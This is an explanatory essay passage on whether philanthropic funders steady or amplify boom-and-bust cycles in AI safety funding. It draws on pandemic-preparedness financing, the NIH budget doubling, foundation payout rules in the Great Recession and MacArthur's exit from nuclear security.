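# Philanthropic funders and the boom-and-bust cycle in AI safety funding

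## What would it mean for a funder to steady a funding cycle, or to sharpen it?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accidental failure, or the pursuit of goals its developers never intended. Foundations, individual donors, AI companies, and governments each pay for part of it.

A *funding cycle* is a repeated rise and fall in the money a field receives, usually after a shock or a change in donors' wealth. Money from foundations and individual donors could dampen the cycle, making the field's income steadier, or add to it, making that income more erratic. AI safety is an awkward case because a few donors supply so much of its charitable money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that an online grantmaking platform keeps up to date, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants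 at $409 million, more than twice the combined total for every other funder in its table. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but neither problem is large enough to change the ranking.

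The same digest also includes some funding from companies and governments. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university-led projects about $1.5 million for a year. Some funds combine philanthropic, company and government money. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, has philanthropic backers alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

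### Panic and neglect

The best-described funding cycle of this sort comes from epidemic policy, where officials speak of *panic and neglect*, meaning a surge of spending during a crisis and then cuts once it recedes. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a December 2017 report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, describes a world that spends heavily on a serious outbreak and then stops paying for preparedness "when the news headlines move on". Peter Sands chaired the group, and the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, supported the report.

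It is unclear who coined the phrase "panic and neglect". Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) credits Sands, and notes that donor money for preparedness rose after the West African Ebola outbreak and then fell. But Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, was already calling for an end to the cycle of panic and neglect in May 2017. He also used the phrase at the Skoll World Forum, where he complained that only two donors still supported the bank's new pandemic financing facility, according to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*. Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) describes a similar idea from the academics Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca, who wrote in 2016 of a "Fear-Apathy Cycle" in which the fearful phase does its own damage because governments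 overreact. The behaviour is older than these names. CIDRAP's *A preparedness trifecta* complained of "preparedness fatigue" when Congress and the Bush administration cut $650 million from pandemic preparedness funding for 2007.

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, point to two ideas from economics to explain why neglect follows panic so reliably. Preparedness is a global public good, meaning its benefits cross borders, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. People and governments also prefer rewards now to rewards later, and the benefits of preparedness come late, if at all. Abhas Jha, writing in the first months of COVID-19, gave a political reason, which disaster specialists call NIMTOF, or "Not In My Term Of Office". Sands wrote in his preface to the working group's report that success in this work consists of nothing happening.

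Unlike a government, a private foundation has no term of office and no voters, so its founder can decide once that a risk matters and fund work on it for twenty years. This is why there is hope that philanthropy might steady a neglected field. But foundations face the public-good problem as much as countries do, since each may prefer that another foundation pay.

A fall in a field's income is not in itself evidence that funders have behaved badly. In the epidemic comparison, part of the fall in spending after an outbreak is sensible, because patients no longer need treating. The neglect is in the cuts to laboratories, surveillance and vaccine research, which will be needed for the next outbreak.

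### Attention shocks and wealth shocks

The cycle of panic and neglect comes from *attention shocks*, which are sudden changes in how much people care about a risk. Donors can also suffer a *wealth shock*, a sudden change in what they can afford, while caring as much as before. The distinction matters because the same funder may handle one kind of shock very well and the other very badly.

Imagine a foundation whose founder settled on AI safety years ago and whose assets are mostly shares in one company. If ministers lose interest in AI and close a grant programme, the foundation carries on and, if it is alert, may take over some of the projects that lost funding. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation cuts its grants, and its grantees lose money for reasons unrelated to their work. The foundation therefore absorbs an attention shock but transmits a wealth shock. A government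 department does roughly the reverse, since it can borrow through a market crash but has trouble defending a budget line that voters have forgotten.

AI safety had its own wealth shock in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency fortune, collapsed. The field is also more exposed to such shocks than a list of its funders suggests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These sources are only partly diversified. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round drew $34.1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. An organisation with grants from both that round and Coefficient Giving therefore still depends,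 to a fair extent, on Moskovitz's fortune.

A donor can try to have more money available when the cause needs it by holding assets that gain value at those times (*mission hedging*). Without some such arrangement, there is no particular reason to expect a donor's portfolio to do well when other funders pull back.

### A test

Call the philanthropic money a field receives in a year P, and all its other money O. The standard measure of how much a quantity swings is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in units of money. The covariance of P and O is positive when they tend to be high in the same years, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The variance of the field's total is then

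Var(P + O) = Var(O) + Var(P) + 2 Cov(P, O).

If the philanthropists had never existed, the variance would have been Var(O). So they reduce it only when the last two terms add up to less than zero, which is to say when

Cov(P, O) < −½ Var(P).

A funder is a *stabilizer* if it makes a field's total funding swing less than it would without that funder, and an *amplifier* if it makes the total swing more.

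*Procyclical* giving, which rises and falls with other money, always fails this condition. *Countercyclical* giving, which moves against other money, may also fail, because it adds variation of its own and steadies the total only if it offsets more variation than it adds. Giving that is unrelated to other money fails unless it is perfectly constant, in which case it leaves the variance unchanged.

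Suppose funding from other sources alternates between 60 in lean years and 140 in good years. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 40, or 40% of the mean. A foundation then adds an average of 50 a year, and only the timing of its giving changes from one case to the next.

| Foundation gives (lean year, fat year) | Field's total (lean year, fat year) | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
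|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60, 140 | 40 | 40% |
| 50, 50 | 110, 190 | 40 | 27% |
| 70, 30 | 130, 170 | 20 | 13% |
| 40, 60 | 100, 200 | 50 | 33% |
| 30, 70 | 90, 210 | 60 | 40% |

The foundation that gives 70 in lean years and 30 in fat ones easily passes the test, because its covariance with other money is −800, far below the threshold of −200 (minus half its own variance). If it instead gave 30 in lean years and 70 in fat ones, it would raise the standard deviation of total funding from 40 to 60.

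The steady foundation doesn't reduce the swing in money terms, and 80 units' worth of research posts still appear and vanish with each turn of the cycle. But it makes the field bigger, so the relative swing falls from 40% to 27%. Both measures are legitimate. The absolute swing is closer to how many people lose their jobs in a bad year, while the relative swing is closer to how much of the field is at risk. The two can even move in opposite directions. In the fourth row, a mildly procyclical foundation, giving 40 and then 60, raises the standard deviation but lowers the relative swing. That foundation is an amplifier by the strict test, though people in the field might still welcome it.

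The same arithmetic applies to wealth shocks. Suppose the foundation ignores the headlines but gives 30 or 70 depending on the price of its shares, independently of what other funders give. The covariance is then zero, so the two variances add, and the standard deviation of total funding rises to about 45. A funder can therefore amplify the cycle even if it ignores fashion.

A funder steadies the cycle only if the correlation between its own giving (P) and everyone else's combined (O) is below −σ(P)/2σ(O), where σ is the standard deviation. Because a correlation cannot go below −1, a funder whose giving swings more than twice as much as everyone else's combined cannot steady the cycle, whatever its timing. A small foundation can therefore concentrate on offsetting changes in others' giving, but a dominant donor first has to limit the swings in its own.

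### What aid economists found

The closest published precedent for this test concerns foreign aid. Economists had worried that erratic aid destabilises poor countries, and Chauvet and Guillaumont (2008) replied in *Aid, Volatility and Growth Again* that aid has to be erratic to compensate for shocks. They measured the volatility of each country's exports, subtracted the volatility of exports plus aid, and called aid stabilising when the difference was positive. This is the comparison above, with exports in place of O.

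Chauvet and Guillaumont found that aid was stabilizing in 71% of 239 observations from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Aid was procyclical in 137 of the observations, but still stabilizing in 88 of those. It was countercyclical in the other 102, but destabilizing in 20 of those because it swung too much. Aid could be both procyclical and stabilizing in the 88 cases, which are the fourth row of the table, because the study uses logarithms and so measures relative swings. Measured in dollars, aid would probably be destabilizing in most of these cases, so the 71% figure applies to relative swings and not to the stricter test.

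*Volatility of Development Aid*, by contrast, compared aid with governments' domestic revenue and concluded that aid was far more volatile, that its influence had been procyclical, and that it had failed both as a stabilizing force and as insurance. Some of the disagreement comes from what aid is compared with. Chauvet and Guillaumont preferred exports because aid itself affects revenue and national income. The same choice arises in AI safety, where a foundation might look steady compared with government grants and erratic compared with company spending. The test's weakest assumption is that it takes O as given, because a foundation might affect both kinds of spending. Officials and companies can give less when they see that a foundation is paying, or more when they see that it takes a subject seriously.

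The result of the test also depends on which money is counted. A *pledge* is a public promise, a *commitment* is a formal grant decision, and a *disbursement* is money actually paid. The totals can differ widely. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had disbursed nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund takes from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. Pledges would show a boom well before any researcher could be paid from it, so disbursements are the better series for the test, though funders publish them less often.

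### When the help comes late

A funder that wants to steady the cycle needs to know where in the cycle it is. Milton Friedman raised this difficulty about government policy in 1948, in a passage quoted in *Milton Friedman's economics and political economy* (Palley, 2014). He pointed out that it takes time to recognise the need for action, more time to act, and still more for the action to have an effect. If these delays are long enough, a policy meant to offset one disturbance adds to the next.

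In the example, responding a year late turns the best policy into the worst. Suppose the foundation follows the best rule in the table, giving 70 when others give little and 30 when they give a lot, but bases its giving on last year's figures. Because lean and fat years alternate, it gives 30 in every lean year and 70 in every fat one.

Annual alternation is an extreme assumption. If lean and fat periods last two years each, the late foundation produces a standard deviation of about 45, still worse than giving a constant sum. If they last three years, the standard deviation is about 38, slightly better than constant giving. The effect of the delay therefore depends on how long it is compared with the slump.

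Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, analyzed a more general version, in which random disturbances hit an economy and a policymaker reacts to the previous period's result. They too judged success by variance. When disturbances tended to persist, reacting gently against them was always better than not reacting, whatever the delay. The policymaker had reason to react less strongly if delays were unpredictable, but not if they were merely long. Friedman's worry therefore seems to support mild countercyclical giving more than none, provided that slumps in the field's funding last a while.

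Delays in AI safety grantmaking vary widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months later. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, takes five days on average to decide on its Rapid Grants, but these are limited to $20,000. Both figures cover only the decision, and leave out the months before a funder notices a problem and the months a grantee spends hiring.

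### Floors and growing needs

An organisation that must meet a payroll may care more about the worst year than about the size of the swings, and every foundation in the table improves the worst year. The steady foundation raises the field's funding in that year from 60 to 110. Even the foundation that gives 30 and 70, which amplifies the swings most, raises it to 90. A funder can therefore improve the worst year without reducing the swings, and calling it an "amplifier" does not mean that the field would be better off without its money.

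A second complication is that the ideal level of funding may change over time. Epidemic preparedness, for example, needs more money early on. McKinsey's *Panic, neglect, panic, neglect* argues for substantial investment over a couple of years to close existing gaps, followed by a smaller steady sum. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness similarly wanted outside donors to concentrate on one-off costs such as laboratories and specialist training, and recipient governments to cover running costs where they could, so that the work would not decline when donors' priorities changed. A donor who followed that advice would give a lot at first and much less later, and the drop would not be a mistake.

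In AI safety, the need for funding is more likely to grow as the systems become more capable and more widely used. If it doubles every three years, a foundation that gives the same amount each year will cover half its original share of the need after three years and a quarter after six. The foundation would be failing the field even though its giving was perfectly stable.

Growth also makes the test harder to apply, because raw variance counts a steady climb as instability. Coefficient Giving went from $409 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026 (the larger figure covers catastrophic risks in general). That would count as a large swing, yet no grantee loses money by it. The usual remedy is to measure swings around a trend. Chauvet and Guillaumont did this in two ways, one of which, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, splits a series into a smooth trend and a leftover cycle. The analyst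 has to choose how stiff the trend should be, and economists using annual data have set the relevant parameter anywhere from about 7 to 100. The stiffer the trend, the more of a two-year surge is classed as a boom rather than as growth. Because there has been substantial AI safety funding for only a decade or so, that choice could determine whether a given funder counts as a stabilizer.

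## Why do sudden rises and falls in money harm a research field?

A research field that receives 50 one year and 150 the next gets less done than one that receives 100 in both, because of *adjustment costs*, the money, time and people that a field loses in changing its size. A lab that expands has to find staff, train them and buy equipment before it produces anything extra. If it then has to shrink, it loses much of what it spent on growing.

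*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) assumes that the costs of adjusting to a change in funding rise faster than the size of the change, so that building five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. A common simplification makes the cost proportional to the square of the change. Adding 100 posts in one year then costs 100², or 10,000 units, while adding 20 a year for five years costs 5 × 20², or 2,000. Rapid growth also raises pay when the supply of scientists is limited, so part of the new money goes to higher salaries for the same people.

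The end of a boom does harm of its own, even if the budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with the accelerator model, which economists devised for factories and machines. A firm that wants more machines buys a lot of them until it has enough, and then buys only replacements. In research, newly trained scientists take the place of new machines. If K is the number of researchers and δ the share who leave each year, the number of openings in year t is

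I(t) = δK(t−1) + [K(t) − K(t−1)].

The first term covers replacing people who leave, and the second covers growth. When growth stops, the second term falls to zero at once, but the people who began training during the boom have yet to enter the field.

Suppose a field has 1,000 research posts and 5% of its researchers leave each year, opening 50 posts. Labs take on 50 trainees a year, who need five years to qualify. The budget then doubles over five years, which pays for 200 extra posts a year, and labs raise their intake of trainees to match current openings.

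| Year | Posts | Openings | People finishing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 50 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 290 | 50 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 290 |
| 11 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |

During the boom, the field has too few trained people and must recruit 1,100 from abroad or from other fields. In the five years after the boom, from year 6 to year 10, 1,350 people finish training but only 500 posts open, which leaves 850 people without a post. If the budget also fell by 5% in year 6, no posts would open that year. Had the field added the same 1,000 posts over twenty years, about 210 people would have been left without a post.

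The labs in this example don't foresee the flat budget. Real labs might, but a lab head would still have a reason to hire trainees, because trainees do most of the hands-on work and will suffer most of the harm if there are too many of them.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

US biomedical research went through a similar rise and fall in funding. Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of such research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen put the real increase at 76% using consumer prices, or 66% using an index of research costs. The real increase over the previous decade had been 40%. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stopped in 2006 and 2007. Adjusted for research costs, spending had fallen by 10.9% by 2007.

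The careers of most academic scientists in the field depend on the R01, NIH's standard grant to a lab head and a team. Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce NIH's annual counts of people who competed for R01s and equivalent grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 6,161 | 7,380 | 8,180 |
| First-time winners | 1,505 (24%) | 1,680 (23%) | 1,354 (17%) |
| Previously funded applicants | 10,978 | 12,647 | 14,766 |
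| Previously funded winners | 4,400 (40%) | 5,243 (41%) | 4,350 (29%) |

Fewer scientists won one of these grants in 2006 than in 1998, although NIH had far more money and about 5,800 more people applied. One reason is that NIH had raised the average award for a new project from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. When its budget stalled, the agency cut the number of grants rather than their size.

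Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often, since a lab head who fears closure would rather submit two proposals than one. The success rate for new R01 projects fell from 24% of submissions in 2003 to 16% in 2006, and among first attempts it fell from 17% to 8%. Writing more proposals left researchers less time to review other people's. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that this also pushed researchers towards safer topics, but they don't measure this effect.

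Some of the problems with biomedical careers in 2006 began before the doubling. The average age at which a scientist won a first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005, which Freeman and Van Reenen treat as a longer trend. The surplus of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary training posts) is also older. The life sciences had about one postdoc for every two tenured scientists in 1987 and about three for every four by 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly, with much of the increase coming from abroad, while the number of lab heads barely changed. The complaint against NIH is that it had the money to improve young scientists' prospects but instead drew more of them into temporary posts to wait for jobs running labs.

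The evidence that the doubling damaged careers is much stronger than the evidence that it produced less science than a slower increase would have. The growth in American biomedical publications did not speed up after 1999, which is consistent with waste. But nobody can observe what a slower increase would have produced, and most of the scientific community believed that the doubling had sped up discovery.

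### Gaps between grants

The effect of funding changes is hard to isolate in national budgets, because so much else changes at the same time. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) follows individual lab staff through tax and earnings records linked to universities' transaction data. It looks at labs whose R01 grants the NIH renewed, and counts a lab as interrupted if more than 30 days passed between the old grant and the new one. It then compares the change in employment among staff of interrupted labs with the change among staff of continuously funded labs over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any fixed difference between the two groups.

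In labs with a single R01, a funding interruption raised by 3 percentage points the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States, a 40% increase from an implied base of about 7.5%. The increase was 6.1 points for trainees and close to zero for faculty. About half of those who lost work because of the gaps seem to have left the country permanently.

All of these labs eventually got their money, so the study isn't simply comparing successful labs with failures. Labs with late renewals may already have been in decline, and the method would not correct for that. But Tham and colleagues found no effect in labs with more than one R01, which is consistent with the harm coming from cash running out. They also found no significant long-run change in university employment, so the damage was concentrated among people at the start of their careers and was small relative to the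 whole workforce.

### Abrupt terminations

Terminations are harder to plan for than late renewals, because a renewal date is known in advance. Between February and August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 grants early, withdrawing $2.45 billion of the $5.08 billion it had awarded to these projects, according to Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. Oliveira and colleagues say that the half already spent was "probably squandered", which seems too strong, since that money had produced over 14,000 publications. The loss is greatest for projects that produce useful results only at the end, such as clinical trials.

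They also conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on early-career researchers. Their data support this only in part, because they didn't compare the terminated grants with the rest of NIH's portfolio. Full professors held 1,044 of the grants and lost half the value of their awards, while assistant professors lost a third of theirs. The better reason to worry about young researchers is that they usually depend on one grant, the situation where Tham and colleagues found harm.

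Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants, estimated that the government had terminated, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025, and that court orders and settlements had helped to restore about 4,550 (The Wall Street Journal, 2026). Universities had already laid off staff and cancelled projects by the time the grants were restored. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* describes a Boston Globe survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts, in which a third of the 367 who replied had laid off workers and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. Those shares could be too high for grantees in general, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

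NIH's yearly totals show almost none of this. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, finds that the agency committed its full budget in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. But in the early summer of 2025 it was running about 20% behind the previous year, and the number of awards fell in both years. This is a limitation of the test for stabilizers and amplifiers, because a variance calculated from annual totals would have missed most of the disruption.

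Fear of cuts may also drive away people who haven't lost any money. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine soon after the policy changes of early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months before. The survey measured intentions, and some of those who didn't expect to stay presumably will.

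The best evidence on effects over decades comes from the early 1970s, when the US Department of Defense cut its funding of university research by nearly two thirds. The money never fully came back. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many for industry. Some became more likely to patent, but overall, science-based innovation in the affected technologies seems to have declined, as did the number of new PhDs. Because the cut was permanent, this evidence probably overstates the harm to a field whose funding recovers after a few years.

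### The case for a boom

A sudden surge of money may still be worth accepting, because it draws people into a field and some of them stay. The number of people competing for NIH grants was a third higher in 2006 than in 1998, even though the real budget had been falling. That overstates the growth in the workforce, because scientists who fail one year try again the next, but the workforce probably still grew a good deal. A larger field may accomplish more than a smaller one would have, even if its middle generation is frustrated.

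Slow growth also has a cost if the problem is urgent. The squared costs above make it possible to say roughly how fast a field should grow. Suppose it wants to add D posts in equal steps over n years. The total adjustment cost is cD²/n, where c is a constant. On average about half of the new posts are missing during the build-up, so if each missing post does b of harm a year, the delay costs bDn/2. The sum of the two is lowest when

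n = √(2cD/b).

If the harm from each missing post is four times as great, the build-up should take half as long. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth. For someone who thinks that dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, the harm from each missing post is very large, and a twenty-year expansion would be absurdly slow.

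But this is an argument for increasing funding quickly, and most of the harm at NIH came when the increases ended. A funder can expand a field fast and still tell people early where the expansion will stop, so that labs don't train people for jobs that will never exist.

### A field of a few thousand people

The surplus should be smaller in AI safety than in biomedicine. Someone who already works in machine learning can move into safety research after months of retraining. In the example above, cutting the training time from five years to one reduces the number left without posts from 850 to 190. Safety researchers also need computing power more than buildings, and they can rent it, so a fall in funding leaves less equipment unused.

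AI safety researchers' skills are in demand elsewhere, which makes a slump less painful for them but possibly worse for the field. A biologist who has trained for ten years will often wait for the next grant round, but a machine learning engineer with a good offer from a technology company may leave and have little reason to return when funding recovers. In a field this small, losing a few dozen experienced people could also limit how many newcomers the rest can supervise in the next boom.

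In the NIH study, a second grant helped labs because it was still paying out when the first lapsed, but both grants came from the same agency. Two grants from one donor would likewise help an AI safety organisation through a late renewal. They would not help if the donor's fortune disappeared, as happened to grantees of the FTX Future Fund in 2022.

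## What makes foundations cut their giving?

A foundation may cut its grants because it has less money or because it wants to spend the money on something else. A stock market crash hits most foundations at once, so many fields lose some income in the same few years and later get most of it back. A change of priorities usually involves a single foundation, but it can end that foundation's support for a field even while its endowment is growing.

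### The 5% rule

A private foundation in the United States must spend about 5% of its investment assets each year on its charitable work. Grants and most of the costs of making them count towards this minimum. The rule sets a minimum for a foundation's *payout*, the share of its assets that it spends in a year. When assets fall, the minimum in dollars falls too, so the foundation can cut its grants but doesn't have to.

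Many foundations spend more than the minimum. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), drawing on a Foundation Center study of 2007 to 2009, reported that almost a fifth of endowed independent foundations had a payout above 10%. But foundations with larger endowments tended to have lower payout rates, generally closer to the minimum.

A foundation that wants a steadier budget can base it on its average assets over several years. Suppose its assets have long stood at 100, fall to 75 in a crash, and recover to 80 and then 85. Each year it spends 5% of either the latest value or the average over the last three years.

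| | Assets | 5% of latest value | 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Crash | 75 | 3.75 | 4.58 |
| One year later | 80 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Two years later | 85 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

The foundation that uses the latest value cuts its spending by a quarter in one year and then starts to grow again. The foundation that uses an average makes no single cut larger than about 8%, and it spends 17.83 in total over the four years, compared with 17.00 for the other. But its cuts go on for three years. When its spending reaches its low point, markets have been recovering for two years and it is spending less than the other foundation.

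Averaging therefore gives grantees time to adjust, but it also prolongs the funding squeeze. A late low point does little harm to a field if other donors are already giving more, but foundations that all average over three years will reach their low points together.

In the last row, a budget of 4.00 is only 4.7% of assets worth 85, which is below the legal minimum of 5%. US law lets a foundation cover the shortfall with what it spent above the minimum in earlier years. This one has 1.08 in credit and needs only 0.25. In a long boom it would build up no credit, so it would have to spend slightly more than 5% of its average assets, or about 5.25% if assets grew by 5% a year.

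*Foundations and the Great Recession*, a review by Candid, which collects data on US foundations, says that between a quarter and a third of them used averages of two or more years. This was much more common among community foundations, which pool gifts from local donors, than among independent foundations (56% against 17%). Early in 2009, Nonprofit Quarterly collected surveys from 15 regional associations of grantmakers, and the answers fit the pattern in the table. Ohio foundations, which reportedly averaged over twelve quarters, warned that 2010 could be much worse than 2009. In the Southeast, 29% of respondents expected to cut grants in 2009, and 63% expected their 2010 totals to fall.

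### Giving in the Great Recession

Estimates of how far foundation giving fell after the 2008 financial crisis range from 2% to 14%, mainly because they cover different foundations and grants.

| Foundations counted | What the figure compares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All US foundations, early estimate | 2009 with 2008 | −8.4% |
| All US foundations, later figure | 2009 with 2008 | −2% |
| 979 large endowed foundations | 2009 with 2008 | −3.7% |
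| About 1,000 of the largest | 2009 with 2007, US grants only, after inflation | −14% |

The first two figures come from the Foundation Center, a research body that later became part of Candid. The claim that giving fell about half as much as assets, in percentage terms, comes from its early estimate. The later figure is based on fuller records and is the better one for foundations as a whole.

The 14% comes from *The Power and Precedent of Countercyclical Grantmaking*, an article that NCFP, a centre for family philanthropy, republished during the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which campaigns for foundations to give more, did the analysis, but it used Candid's data. Consumer prices rose by less than 4% between 2007 and 2009, so inflation explains only a small part of the gap between 2% and 14%. Leaving out grants abroad probably explains more of it,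 because that removes much of the Gates Foundation's giving at a time when its spending was rising.

For a charity that worked in the United States and relied on large foundations, 14% was probably the more accurate figure. The grants stayed 10% to 15% below their 2007 level until 2014, although US foundations' assets had passed their 2007 peak by 2012. Averaging would produce a lag of about that length, but most foundations didn't average, so caution must account for some of the delay.

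The 979 endowed foundations increased their grants from $16.6 billion to $17.0 billion in 2008, even though their assets fell by 24%, from $351.8 billion to $266.0 billion. Grants then fell to $16.4 billion in 2009. Total spending, which includes running costs, fell by the same $0.6 billion, so Nonprofit Quarterly concluded that grantees had absorbed the whole cut. More than two thirds of the foundations in a survey at the end of 2009 said they had reduced operating expenses to protect their giving, but any such savings were too small to show up in these totals.

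Foundations with similar losses behaved very differently. Of the 1,000 or so largest, 496 gave less within the United States in 2009 than in 2007. But the California Endowment, a health foundation, gave 23% more, and the Lumina Foundation, which works on access to higher education, gave 98% more. The Gates Foundation raised its spending from $3.3 billion in 2008 to a planned $3.8 billion in 2009, or about 7% of its assets. That increase was about 1% of all US foundation giving, and without it the total would have fallen by roughly 3% instead of 2%.

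### The price of holding steady

The case against raising payout in a slump is that money spent then can't grow in the recovery. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder that cut its grants after 2008, made this case in a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay during the pandemic. A foundation that pays out 5% must earn 5% plus inflation to keep its spending power, and 27 of the largest US foundations had averaged returns of only 5.8% a year since the Great Recession. Even with its cuts, Hewlett took a decade to rebuild its endowment to its level at the end of 2007. Another large foundation, which the essay doesn't name, overspent in the recession, which left its grants budget more than a third smaller than it would otherwise have been.

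The essay also describes a moral hazard. Today's grantees thank the people who decide to spend more, but the burden falls on later staff and on grantees who may not yet exist.

Suppose the foundation in the earlier example spends 5.00 every year through the crash and the two years after it. That is 3.00 more in total than if it had spent 5% of its latest value each year. Ignoring lost investment returns, it ends with about 82 instead of 85, and its later budgets are about 3.5% smaller. This seems a small loss for sparing grantees a 25% cut. But 5% of 82 is 4.10, so unless markets keep rising, the foundation still has to cut its spending by 18% when it returns to its usual payout. The policy works well in a short slump but only postpones the cut in a long one, and a board can't tell in the first year how long the slump will last.

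The two foundations that raised their giving so sharply ended up smaller. Between 2007 and 2017, the California Endowment's inflation-adjusted assets fell from $5.7 billion to $3.8 billion, and Lumina's fell from $1.7 billion to $1.3 billion. Neither chief executive expressed regret. A few years of extra grants probably don't fully explain declines that large, since investment returns and spending in other years also matter.

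Hewlett prepared for the next crash by leaving part of its budget unallocated. As its endowment recovered, it put about 40% of each year's growth into flexible funds that no programme relied on. It expects these funds to absorb a market fall of 20% to 25% before it has to consider cutting support for continuing work.

In 2020 some campaigners asked Congress to make foundations double their payout for at least three years. Ely and Calabrese (2025) conclude in *Shaking the foundations* that the pandemic led to more flexible grants and some extra giving, but that foundations avoided a stricter payout rule. Smith Arrillaga (2026) makes a similar complaint in *We’re researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy’s response is not enough*, arguing that US foundations are failing nonprofits in distress while holding $1.8 trillion. A crash in assets isn't what is holding foundations back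 this time.

### Living donors

The payout rule applies only to money already in a foundation. A billionaire who keeps a fortune in shares, and moves money into a foundation when the foundation is ready to make grants, can give away a fifth of that fortune one year and nothing the next.

This freedom could make living donors better or worse than endowments at steadying a field. They can refill a foundation after a crash, which neither the California Endowment nor Lumina could count on. According to the Hewlett essay, most of the big new donors also say they plan to spend their fortunes within a limited time, so they have less reason to protect capital in a slump. But a founder's wealth is often concentrated in one company, whose shares can fall much further than a diversified endowment. A couple can also change its mind more easily than a board with a long-standing programme and staff to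 run it, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from some causes. AI safety depends mostly on living donors, so the way endowed foundations behaved in 2008 is a rather rough guide to what its funders would do in a crash.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation was among the few foundations that announced at the height of the financial crisis that they would give more in 2009 than in 2008. In February 2021, when there was no such crisis, it announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons.

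The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's grants to the nuclear field at $460 million over three decades, plus another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The money paid for policy research, specialist training, and unofficial talks between countries whose governments were barely speaking.

MacArthur's share of the field's philanthropic money is uncertain. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* cites one estimate of 54% of $51.9 million in 2018 and another of 45% of $81 million. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives about $15 million out of $47 million a year, or 32%. A few months later, Toma, who ran an association of peace and security funders, and a colleague put the share for the previous year at nearly 60% in a Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion article, *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present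 Danger* (2022). Single-year shares probably vary so much because a few large grants can dominate a small field. Toma's 32% is less sensitive to any one year because MacArthur's $15 million is a seven-year average. All of these shares are below Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety grants, which is over two thirds in Manifund's table.

#### The reasons and the reply

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with transformative goals. This one aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. A 2020 evaluation found that grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear risk, but it found no "line of sight" to a stronger international nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, the staff who ran the programme,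 gives this lack of a line of sight as the reason for closing it.

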